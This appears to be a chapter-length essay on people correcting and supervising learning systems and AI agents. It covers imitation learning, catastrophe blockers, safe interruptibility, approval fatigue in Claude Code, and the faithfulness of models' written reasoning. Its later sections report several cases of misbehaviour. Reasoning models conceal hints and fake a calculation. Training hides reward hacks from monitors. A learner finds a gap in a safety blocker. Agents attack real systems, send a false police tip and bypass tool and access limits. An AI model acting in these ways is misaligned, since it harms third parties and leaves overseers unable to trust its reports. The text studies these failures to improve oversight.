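| A veto: blocks one cut | This action was unacceptable here | Only cuts that look just like this one are unacceptable |
| A preference: picks the better of two recorded days | Which outcomes the operator values more | The operator weighed every difference between the two days |
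| A changed reward: raises the penalty for cutting B | A new trade-off | Anything the reward leaves out is free |
| A constraint: limits the number of cuts to B | What it must not do | Anything within the limit is fine |

Researchers usually sort these methods by technique. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, uses five categories: feedback, demonstrations, shared control, queries to a person, and explanations. One intervention can fit several categories. An operator who takes over stops the controller's current behavior, demonstrates an alternative, and implies that the alternative is better. Methods for learning from takeovers differ mainly in which of these signals they use.

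### DAgger and the states a learner reaches

A system that learns only from demonstrations has the same weakness as a surrogate tree trained only on a network's recordings: it has no examples of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at an average rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the copy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

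$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the extra cost could be 100, the maximum possible over 100 steps. This could happen if the copy always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right on the expert's route. Its average error on that route is only 1 percent, but it leaves the route at the first step, never returns, and may get every later step wrong. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the run and the copy never recovers from one, it still spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course.

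VIPER adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) for decision trees. DAgger's loop is the same, except that the expert can be a person. The first policy copies the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the algorithm trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. The developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

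With enough rounds and enough data in each, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If $u=1$, the main term is 1 instead of 100.

This improvement requires that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to 100. The expert also has to keep labelling, since the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$. And $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the learners visit. These may be stranger than the expert's own, and the right actions in them harder to copy, so $\epsilon$ may not stay at 0.01.

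On the controller's hot afternoons, $u$ is 2. Draining the battery by mistake raises the average cost from 4 to 6, and the operator can't refill it before the evening. A controller with a 1 percent error rate would make this mistake about once in 100 hot afternoons and lose 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger beat earlier methods on both. But it only brings a policy closer to its expert, so if the operator who labels the data always cuts B, the controller will learn to do the same.

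### Who decides when to step in

In DAgger's simplest form, the expert labels situations afterward, without touching the controls. Many later methods let a person take over while the system is running, and they differ in who decides when that happens. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts two descendants of DAgger. The supervisor decides in HG-DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger decides based on how novel and risky the situation is. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions another robot system that bases human assistance on the policy's uncertainty.

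A person who decides when to intervene can react to anything they notice, but they have to watch the whole time, and attention fades. A system that requests help lets the person do other work, but it won't send a request when it has high confidence in a wrong decision. The power controller has cut B many times and can predict the consequences exactly, so a test for novelty and risk would never trigger a request about B.

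Software can also intervene. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an early system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier learns from people to recognise unsafe states and then hands control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations. The system in *UniIntervene++* trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy. The agent chooses when to step in, what to do, and when to give control back, though a person can still override it.

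### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a system could learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error. Reinforcement learning alone can't do this, because a learner without a model of the world has to try a bad action, or a similar one, to find out that it is bad. The researchers therefore had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, blocking the learner's catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. The learner also received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's vetoes and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

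The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the learners still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on a different agent that the researchers had trained to seek out catastrophes.

In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. Learners could score more points by dying at the right moment, because this let them repeat an easy level. The first Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the learner found a way to die by going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger because that position looked so different from its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels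 and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any oversight, the rate was 0.005.

Human labour was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs for each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempt. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about four and a half hours. But a learner that already avoids the forbidden zone produces only one attempt in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. So the safer a learner is to begin with, the longer a person has to watch it to train a filter. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many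 rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year.

A person could prevent all of these catastrophes at the last moment, but many real ones have to be prevented earlier. If a battery is empty during an evening surge, that is the result of a decision made in the afternoon, and an operator who waits until the evening to step in is too late.

### Teaching robots by taking over

Recent work on robot arms has the more modest aim of helping the robot learn faster. The robot is allowed to fail many times in training, and a person corrects it with a handheld controller. Methods are usually compared with HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and learns from all of this data by reinforcement learning.

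Two 2026 papers report improvements on HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which adds a preference signal to segments of the robot's behaviour that people corrected. *UniIntervene* (2026) introduces an automated intervention agent. Each paper tested its method on five tasks with a real arm:

| Comparison with HIL-SERL | Success | Human effort |
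|---|---|---|
| PACT, average of five tasks | 82.5% instead of 58.0% | In control for 32.3% of steps instead of 47.1% |
| PACT, assembly task | 62.5% after 122 minutes instead of 10.0% after 140 | Not given separately |
| UniIntervene, average of five tasks | 8.6% higher | 57% less intervention |

The share of steps under human control understates the work, because a person also has to watch the rest. On the assembly task, about two hours of supervised training produced a robot that still failed three times in eight. Demonstrations also take time to collect. In *Res-HIL* (2026), 100 of them took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 for inserting a vent and 60 for handling a cable. A factory that wants one skill can manage this, but each additional skill adds to the total time.

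Developers often test such methods on simulated people first, which is cheaper but requires assumptions about how people intervene. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked those assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised simulated robots in 24 training runs. People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled for a while. The estimated value of the robot's action hardly differed between moments when people stepped in and moments when they didn't, contrary to the common assumption that people react to a single bad action.

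Their corrections were also worse than their own demonstrations. The robot's final policy often preferred other actions in the same situations, perhaps because it had learned to grasp an object from the left while the person kept showing it a grasp from the right. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, also treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. It cites a finding that a badly matched handover can make a robot's hand jump and leave it performing worse afterward.

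These results suggest why some ways of learning from takeovers do badly. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover starts, but if people react to a long stall, the action just before the takeover may be no worse than the twenty before it. HG-DAgger copies the corrections as if they were good demonstrations. When four people supervised simulated robots using six methods, RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the allotted time, and HG-DAgger learned something but relied too much on imitation.

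Teegavarapu and colleagues propose giving a small bonus $b$ to the steps a person controlled, so that the robot explores in that direction without having to copy exactly. This could easily backfire. If an operator takes over whenever the controller drains the battery, and takeovers earn a bonus, the controller will learn to drain the battery in order to be corrected. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. On a step under human control, the target for the optimistic estimate is

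$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The optimistic estimate guides the robot's behaviour, but the robot estimates future value with $Q_{\text{task}}$, which excludes the bonus. The bonus therefore can't propagate back to the action that made the person step in.

On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of other methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained robot model on two-armed tasks. With Q-OIL, the model put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while with the best competing method it never did. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the best competing method, but luck could easily explain a gap that size in so few attempts.

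### Correcting the reason behind an action

Overriding a cut affects only that afternoon. If the controller made the cut because it uses a surge probability of 0.3 when the true value is 0.1, correcting that number would prevent the same mistake on every such afternoon. But the operator must first know that the number caused the decision. Explanations could therefore make corrections more useful by showing people which belief or priority to change.

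There is much less research on correcting a system's reasoning than on correcting its actions. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) survey systems in which people and software repeatedly show and correct each other's reasoning, an approach they call "Learn Together", but they exclude reinforcement learning systems. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and position paper, argues that better explanations could help people at every phase from development to deployment.

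Two experiments by a team at MIT come closest to a direct test. Both start from a weakness of demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They keep the mug upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem in a formula for how likely a person is to demonstrate a trajectory $\tau$:

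$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the person didn't care about a feature or didn't pay attention to it.

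One robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than would be expected if the person had been paying attention to them. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It relies on the new demonstrations to learn about that feature and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways. In one condition, the robot simply asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the task as it currently understood it, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers then measured how the learned reward changed, on a scale where 1 is the whole range between the best and worst test trajectories:

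| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Watching the robot's behaviour was no more useful than getting no information, even though the researchers had told everyone all four goals of the task. Naming the feature helped significantly, but the gain was only about 2 percent of the scale, and it came from the explanation and the special weighting of the new demonstrations together. The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers supplied the right feature.

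In a second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated trajectories. Another 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without an explanation of which feature to focus on. The explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and helped more when the robot also discarded what it had wrongly inferred about that feature from the earlier demonstrations. With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the conditions showed no clear preference for explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

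The problem that participant noticed also appeared in simulations with one poorly taught feature, where explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. If people think only about the laptop, their answers show that distance from the laptop matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the mug upright. The method caps the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the laptop grows, the others shrink. Similarly, an operator who answers questions only about cuts to B could teach the controller to avoid those cuts in evening surges regardless of the consequences. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

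A wrong explanation also does damage. When the simulated robot mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discarded good information and needed several answers to make up for the loss.

There is some evidence that people can supply a missing priority when a robot correctly names it. The experiments involved small groups, one tabletop task and one research team. They didn't test whether people can notice and correct a false reason given by a system, as an operator would have to do with the surge probability.

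### When interruptions bias learning

A person who interrupts a learning system may teach it something by accident. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, less than it gets for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot might also learn to disable its off switch if being switched off reduces its reward.

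Orseau and Armstrong's solution requires an interruption to replace the system's action, as if the system had briefly followed another policy, rather than change how the world responds. The learning algorithm must also be able to ignore the replacement. They call a system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

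Q-learning meets this condition, and a similar algorithm called Sarsa doesn't. They differ in how they value the next situation $s'$ when they update an estimate:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the system took it. This makes it an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Sarsa uses the next action taken, even if a person forced it.

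Suppose an operator steps in on half of all evenings and holds the battery in reserve, so that a surge costs 20 even though the battery is full. Under Sarsa, the estimated cost of an afternoon cut rises to $4+0.3\times0.5\times20=7$. Draining the battery in the afternoon still costs 6, so the controller switches to draining it, and the operator has no charge left to hold in reserve. Under Q-learning, the estimated cost of the cut stays at 4, because the estimate is based on the best evening action, which is still to discharge the battery.

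| What happens on half of all evenings | Cost of cutting under Q-learning | Cost of cutting under Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 4 | 4 |
| The operator replaces "discharge" with "hold" | 4 | 7 |
| The operator secretly disconnects the battery | 7 | 7 |

In the last row, the controller's records show that it discharged the battery and that the neighbourhoods lost power anyway, so even Q-learning is misled. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point about how to interrupt a system. It adds that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, aren't safely interruptible either, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

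The proof for Q-learning requires that the system can still try every action in every situation often enough. An operator who always stepped in from the start would prevent this. Interruptions must therefore leave the system some chance to act on its own choice at first, and can become certain only gradually. This is a problem if the operator needs to prevent a disaster from the start. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several systems that learn at once.

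Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. As long as the nervous operator keeps stepping in, the Q-learning controller's cuts actually cost 7 on average, and draining would be better. Orseau and Armstrong accept this because they assume that the reward is correct and the interruptions are external to the task. The Blocker scheme and RLIF are based on the opposite assumption, that an interruption is evidence of a mistake, so they penalise the system for being interrupted. Designers have to decide which assumption fits. For example, a system should learn nothing from a maintenance shutdown, but it probably should learn from a driver grabbing the wheel.

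### Changing the reward or adding a constraint

An operator who knows what is wrong can edit the reward directly, but the system then re-optimises all its behaviour, often with side effects. For example, an operator who wants to protect residents from power cuts might raise the penalty for cutting either neighbourhood from 4 to 7. Draining the battery has an average penalty of 6, so the system now does that instead of making the afternoon cuts. But both neighbourhoods now lose power in a surge on three evenings in ten. If the actual harm of a cut is still 4, the change has raised the average harm from 4 to 6.

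A constraint sets a limit instead. In a constrained MDP, the system maximises its reward among the policies that keep some other total below a ceiling $d$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le d$$

A penalty on cuts controls their number only indirectly, while a constraint lets the operator set the number, even if the system then does worse on its other objectives. This matters if the aim is to share ten cuts equally between neighbourhoods A and B. Raising the penalty for cutting B above the penalty for cutting A would, as before, send every cut to A. No pair of fixed penalties can guarantee five cuts each, but a limit of five per neighbourhood does.

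The formula above, however, restricts only the average. A controller could toss one coin at the start of the summer and give all ten cuts to the loser, and each neighbourhood would still expect five. A strict limit of five prevents this, but the controller then has to keep count, and it could be forced to cut A on a day when A's hospital has lost its backup generator. If the operator adds a rule against cutting hospitals, there may be days when no permitted action is left. Nashed and colleagues describe rule sets that are expressive, effective and general as "exceedingly difficult to generate". They also cite work by Wen and colleagues that uses constrained MDPs for fairness, but only for problems whose rewards and transitions can be separated in a particular way.

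Saunders and colleagues compared a penalty with a hard block. After the human phase of training, one version of their learner received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them. In Pong, it never stopped causing them, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could gain in a game. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its training no longer included examples of what happened there, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and random choice in a learner with the hard block, it stopped attempting catastrophes altogether.

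A hard block worked in Pong where the penalty failed, because it doesn't depend on what the learner remembers. The Blocker learned its limit from a person's vetoes, so nobody had to write the rule down. But a rule learned this way covers only situations similar to the examples, and in Road Runner the learner found a corner of the screen that the examples didn't cover.

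## Supervising a system while it acts

In Road Runner, people had to notice that the Blocker was failing before they could retrain it. Operators of power plants, cars and software agents also rely on people to catch what rules and filters miss. Whether those people succeed depends partly on when they can intervene.

### Four kinds of supervision

A person can supervise a running system in four ways:

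- Approving each step: the system proposes an action and waits for consent.
- Watching with the power to stop: the system acts unless someone halts it.
- Answering when asked: the system works alone and consults a person when it is unsure.
- Reviewing afterwards: someone reads the record and corrects the system for next time.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for any of these. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that it obscures how people and machines work together, including whether the machine needs a positive instruction or acts unless halted. Each arrangement would miss something different in the power example:

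| Kind of supervision | What happens on a hot afternoon | What the operator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The controller proposes cutting B and waits | That B loses every time, since each cut looks reasonable |
| Watching | The controller cuts B unless the operator stops it | Anything that happens while their attention is elsewhere |
| Answering when asked | The controller asks only if it doubts its forecast | Confident mistakes, and ties that the code breaks |
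| Reviewing afterwards | The operator reads the log at the end of the month | Little, but B has already lost power |

A sequential system that needs human approval for each step may have no safe way to wait for an answer. If the controller asks for permission to cut B and nobody answers, demand still exceeds what the plant can generate, so the battery drains. Failing to answer therefore has the same effect as choosing to drain the battery, which costs 6 on average instead of 4.

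### Catching every bad step

Suppose a reviewer catches each bad step with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If a run contains 20 bad steps, the chance of catching all of them is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

At least one of the 20 bad steps gets through 88 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of catching all 20, the reviewer would have to catch each one with a probability of about 0.995.

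This matters most if each bad step does its own damage. If the steps form a chain, such as finding a password, logging in and copying files, blocking any one of them may be enough, and the same reviewer will almost certainly block at least one. The calculation also assumes the reviewer is as alert at the last step as at the first.

Reviewers can also block good steps. Suppose an operator dislikes cutting power to a neighbourhood, and so overrides every cut and uses the battery instead. The expected cost of a hot afternoon rises from 4 to 6. But there is no surge on seven evenings in ten, so the operator usually sees no harm. Three overrides in a row will pass without a surge about a third of the time.

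This operator's experience is misleading. Every cut visibly harms someone, an override usually doesn't, and a surge that arrives when the battery is empty can look like bad luck with the weather. As in the hindsight calculation, single evenings are poor evidence, so the operator would have to compare total costs over many afternoons to discover the mistake.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information about what the system is doing, time to judge it, the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to act. Human factors research, which began with pilots and plant operators, shows why these are hard to provide.

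People may not take in the information on a screen. In a 1995 experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an automated adviser, which then failed. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason was that automation had made people passive. A power plant operator who has watched the controller for a month may similarly have stopped keeping track of the battery.

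People may also use a machine's output as a substitute for checking, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to point out than people without the aid did. Some people with the aid also followed its wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

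A supervisor who first has to work out what is happening has little time to act. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her. The driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at a phone. An attentive driver could have used those seconds to brake or steer away. The board criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

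Competence is a harder problem, because a good system may be better at the task than its supervisor. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it otherwise. This is probably because a supervisor has to know when to overrule the system, and someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at judging that too. If so, a better system could make its human supervisor less useful, at least for ordinary decisions.

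Authority can cause problems even when supervisors are competent. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe an employment service in which an algorithm recommends who should get a training course and a caseworker makes the final decision. If caseworkers can overrule any recommendation, the managers who chose the algorithm have no control over the result. Even if caseworkers can change only a small share of recommendations, managers who ignore those changes may choose the wrong algorithm. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that does best under the most damaging changes that supervisors are allowed to make:

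$$\mathcal{A}^*=\arg\max_{\mathcal{A}}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mathcal{A})}F(\pi)$$

Here $\Pi(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of policies that could result from supervisors' changes, and $F$ measures how well a policy serves the managers' aims. Tschiatschek and colleagues also want supervisors to know those aims and to coordinate when they are responsible for different groups.

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have an operator who can veto cuts there. B loses 4 from a cut but only 3 on average if the controller drains the battery, so B's operator vetoes the cut. If the controller then tries to cut A instead, A's operator vetoes that cut for the same reason. The controller therefore drains the battery every time. Both operators have judged their own neighbourhood's interests correctly, but the expected total loss has risen from 4 to 6.

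### Approving an agent's commands

The best recent data on supervision comes from language-model agents, because the companies that run them can count every approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97 percent.

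Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence against assuming that a reviewer stays equally alert throughout a session.

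The company also ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of them. Its figures make it possible to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone caught 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. The gain was small because the testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the check allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

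The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have cared less about the files than people do about their own. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the findings to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that people can't safely confirm an action every few steps. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

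Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. But it found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and that 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default.

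### Interruptions and questions

Some people who stop approving each step start watching instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which they interrupt the agent | 5% | about 9% |

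A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted in time. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

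Most turns are too short for anyone's attention to fade; the median is about 45 seconds. But the longest turns have grown quickly. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A person who watches an agent for that long has much the same job as the Uber driver.

Alternatively, the agent can stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The agent may not be stopping at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges, and it has no reason to ask about a risk it doesn't recognise.

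Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, so they were less involved where supervision was most difficult. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring, but Claude classified each action separately, and Anthropic couldn't reconstruct how the actions fitted together.

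### Showing the plan first

A plan lets a supervisor judge a series of steps at once. If the controller showed its operator a plan to cut B on each of the next ten hot afternoons, the operator would notice the repetition immediately. The operator could easily miss it if the same ten requests came one at a time over a summer.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Nobody recorded whether users rejected them because they had spotted a danger or because they preferred another approach. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, which is necessary for better oversight but doesn't guarantee it.

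In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent made a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But people put too much trust in plans that were plausible but wrong. Every participant's agent made a plan, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a plan improves on having none.

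Approving a plan also doesn't settle what happens when conditions change. If an operator approves "drain the battery" at noon and the forecast worsens at three o'clock, the controller needs either a new approval or permission to depart from the plan. Requesting approval after every change brings back the approval fatigue that the plan was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise would be for the operator to approve limits along with the plan, such as a maximum number of cuts to B, and for the controller to request approval again only when it needs to exceed them.

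### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A supervisor can read this reasoning as the agent works, which makes it the most convenient explanation of any sequential system. Like other explanations, however, it can be plausible without being faithful.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When hints changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

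Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model's internal activity and found a mechanism for one such case. They gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, in which the last step was to multiply by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate result of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as though it had calculated it.

These tests use short questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything down. METR (2025) describes research that found written reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. This is encouraging for people who supervise agents, because agents' tasks often take many steps.

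Even candid reasoning may have little effect on what a model does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Anyone reading its reasoning at the time would have had good warning, even though that reasoning did not guarantee caution.

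Training can make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts here are reward hacks, which earn a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

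| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who relied on hacking-related terms would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

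In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to this penalty, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An operator who wants to use written reasoning as an explanation should therefore correct the agent's actions, not the reasoning.

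### How long mistakes go unnoticed

Reviewers who work afterwards have time to think, but a mistake may go unreviewed for a long time. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

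The model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal details and any destructive submission. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Nobody had to approve the message before it was sent, and anyone who did would probably have stopped it. The police system marked the tip as spam, and officers did not investigate it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

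Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case and several others on 9 October. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. As Bot Mutiny reported, the company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

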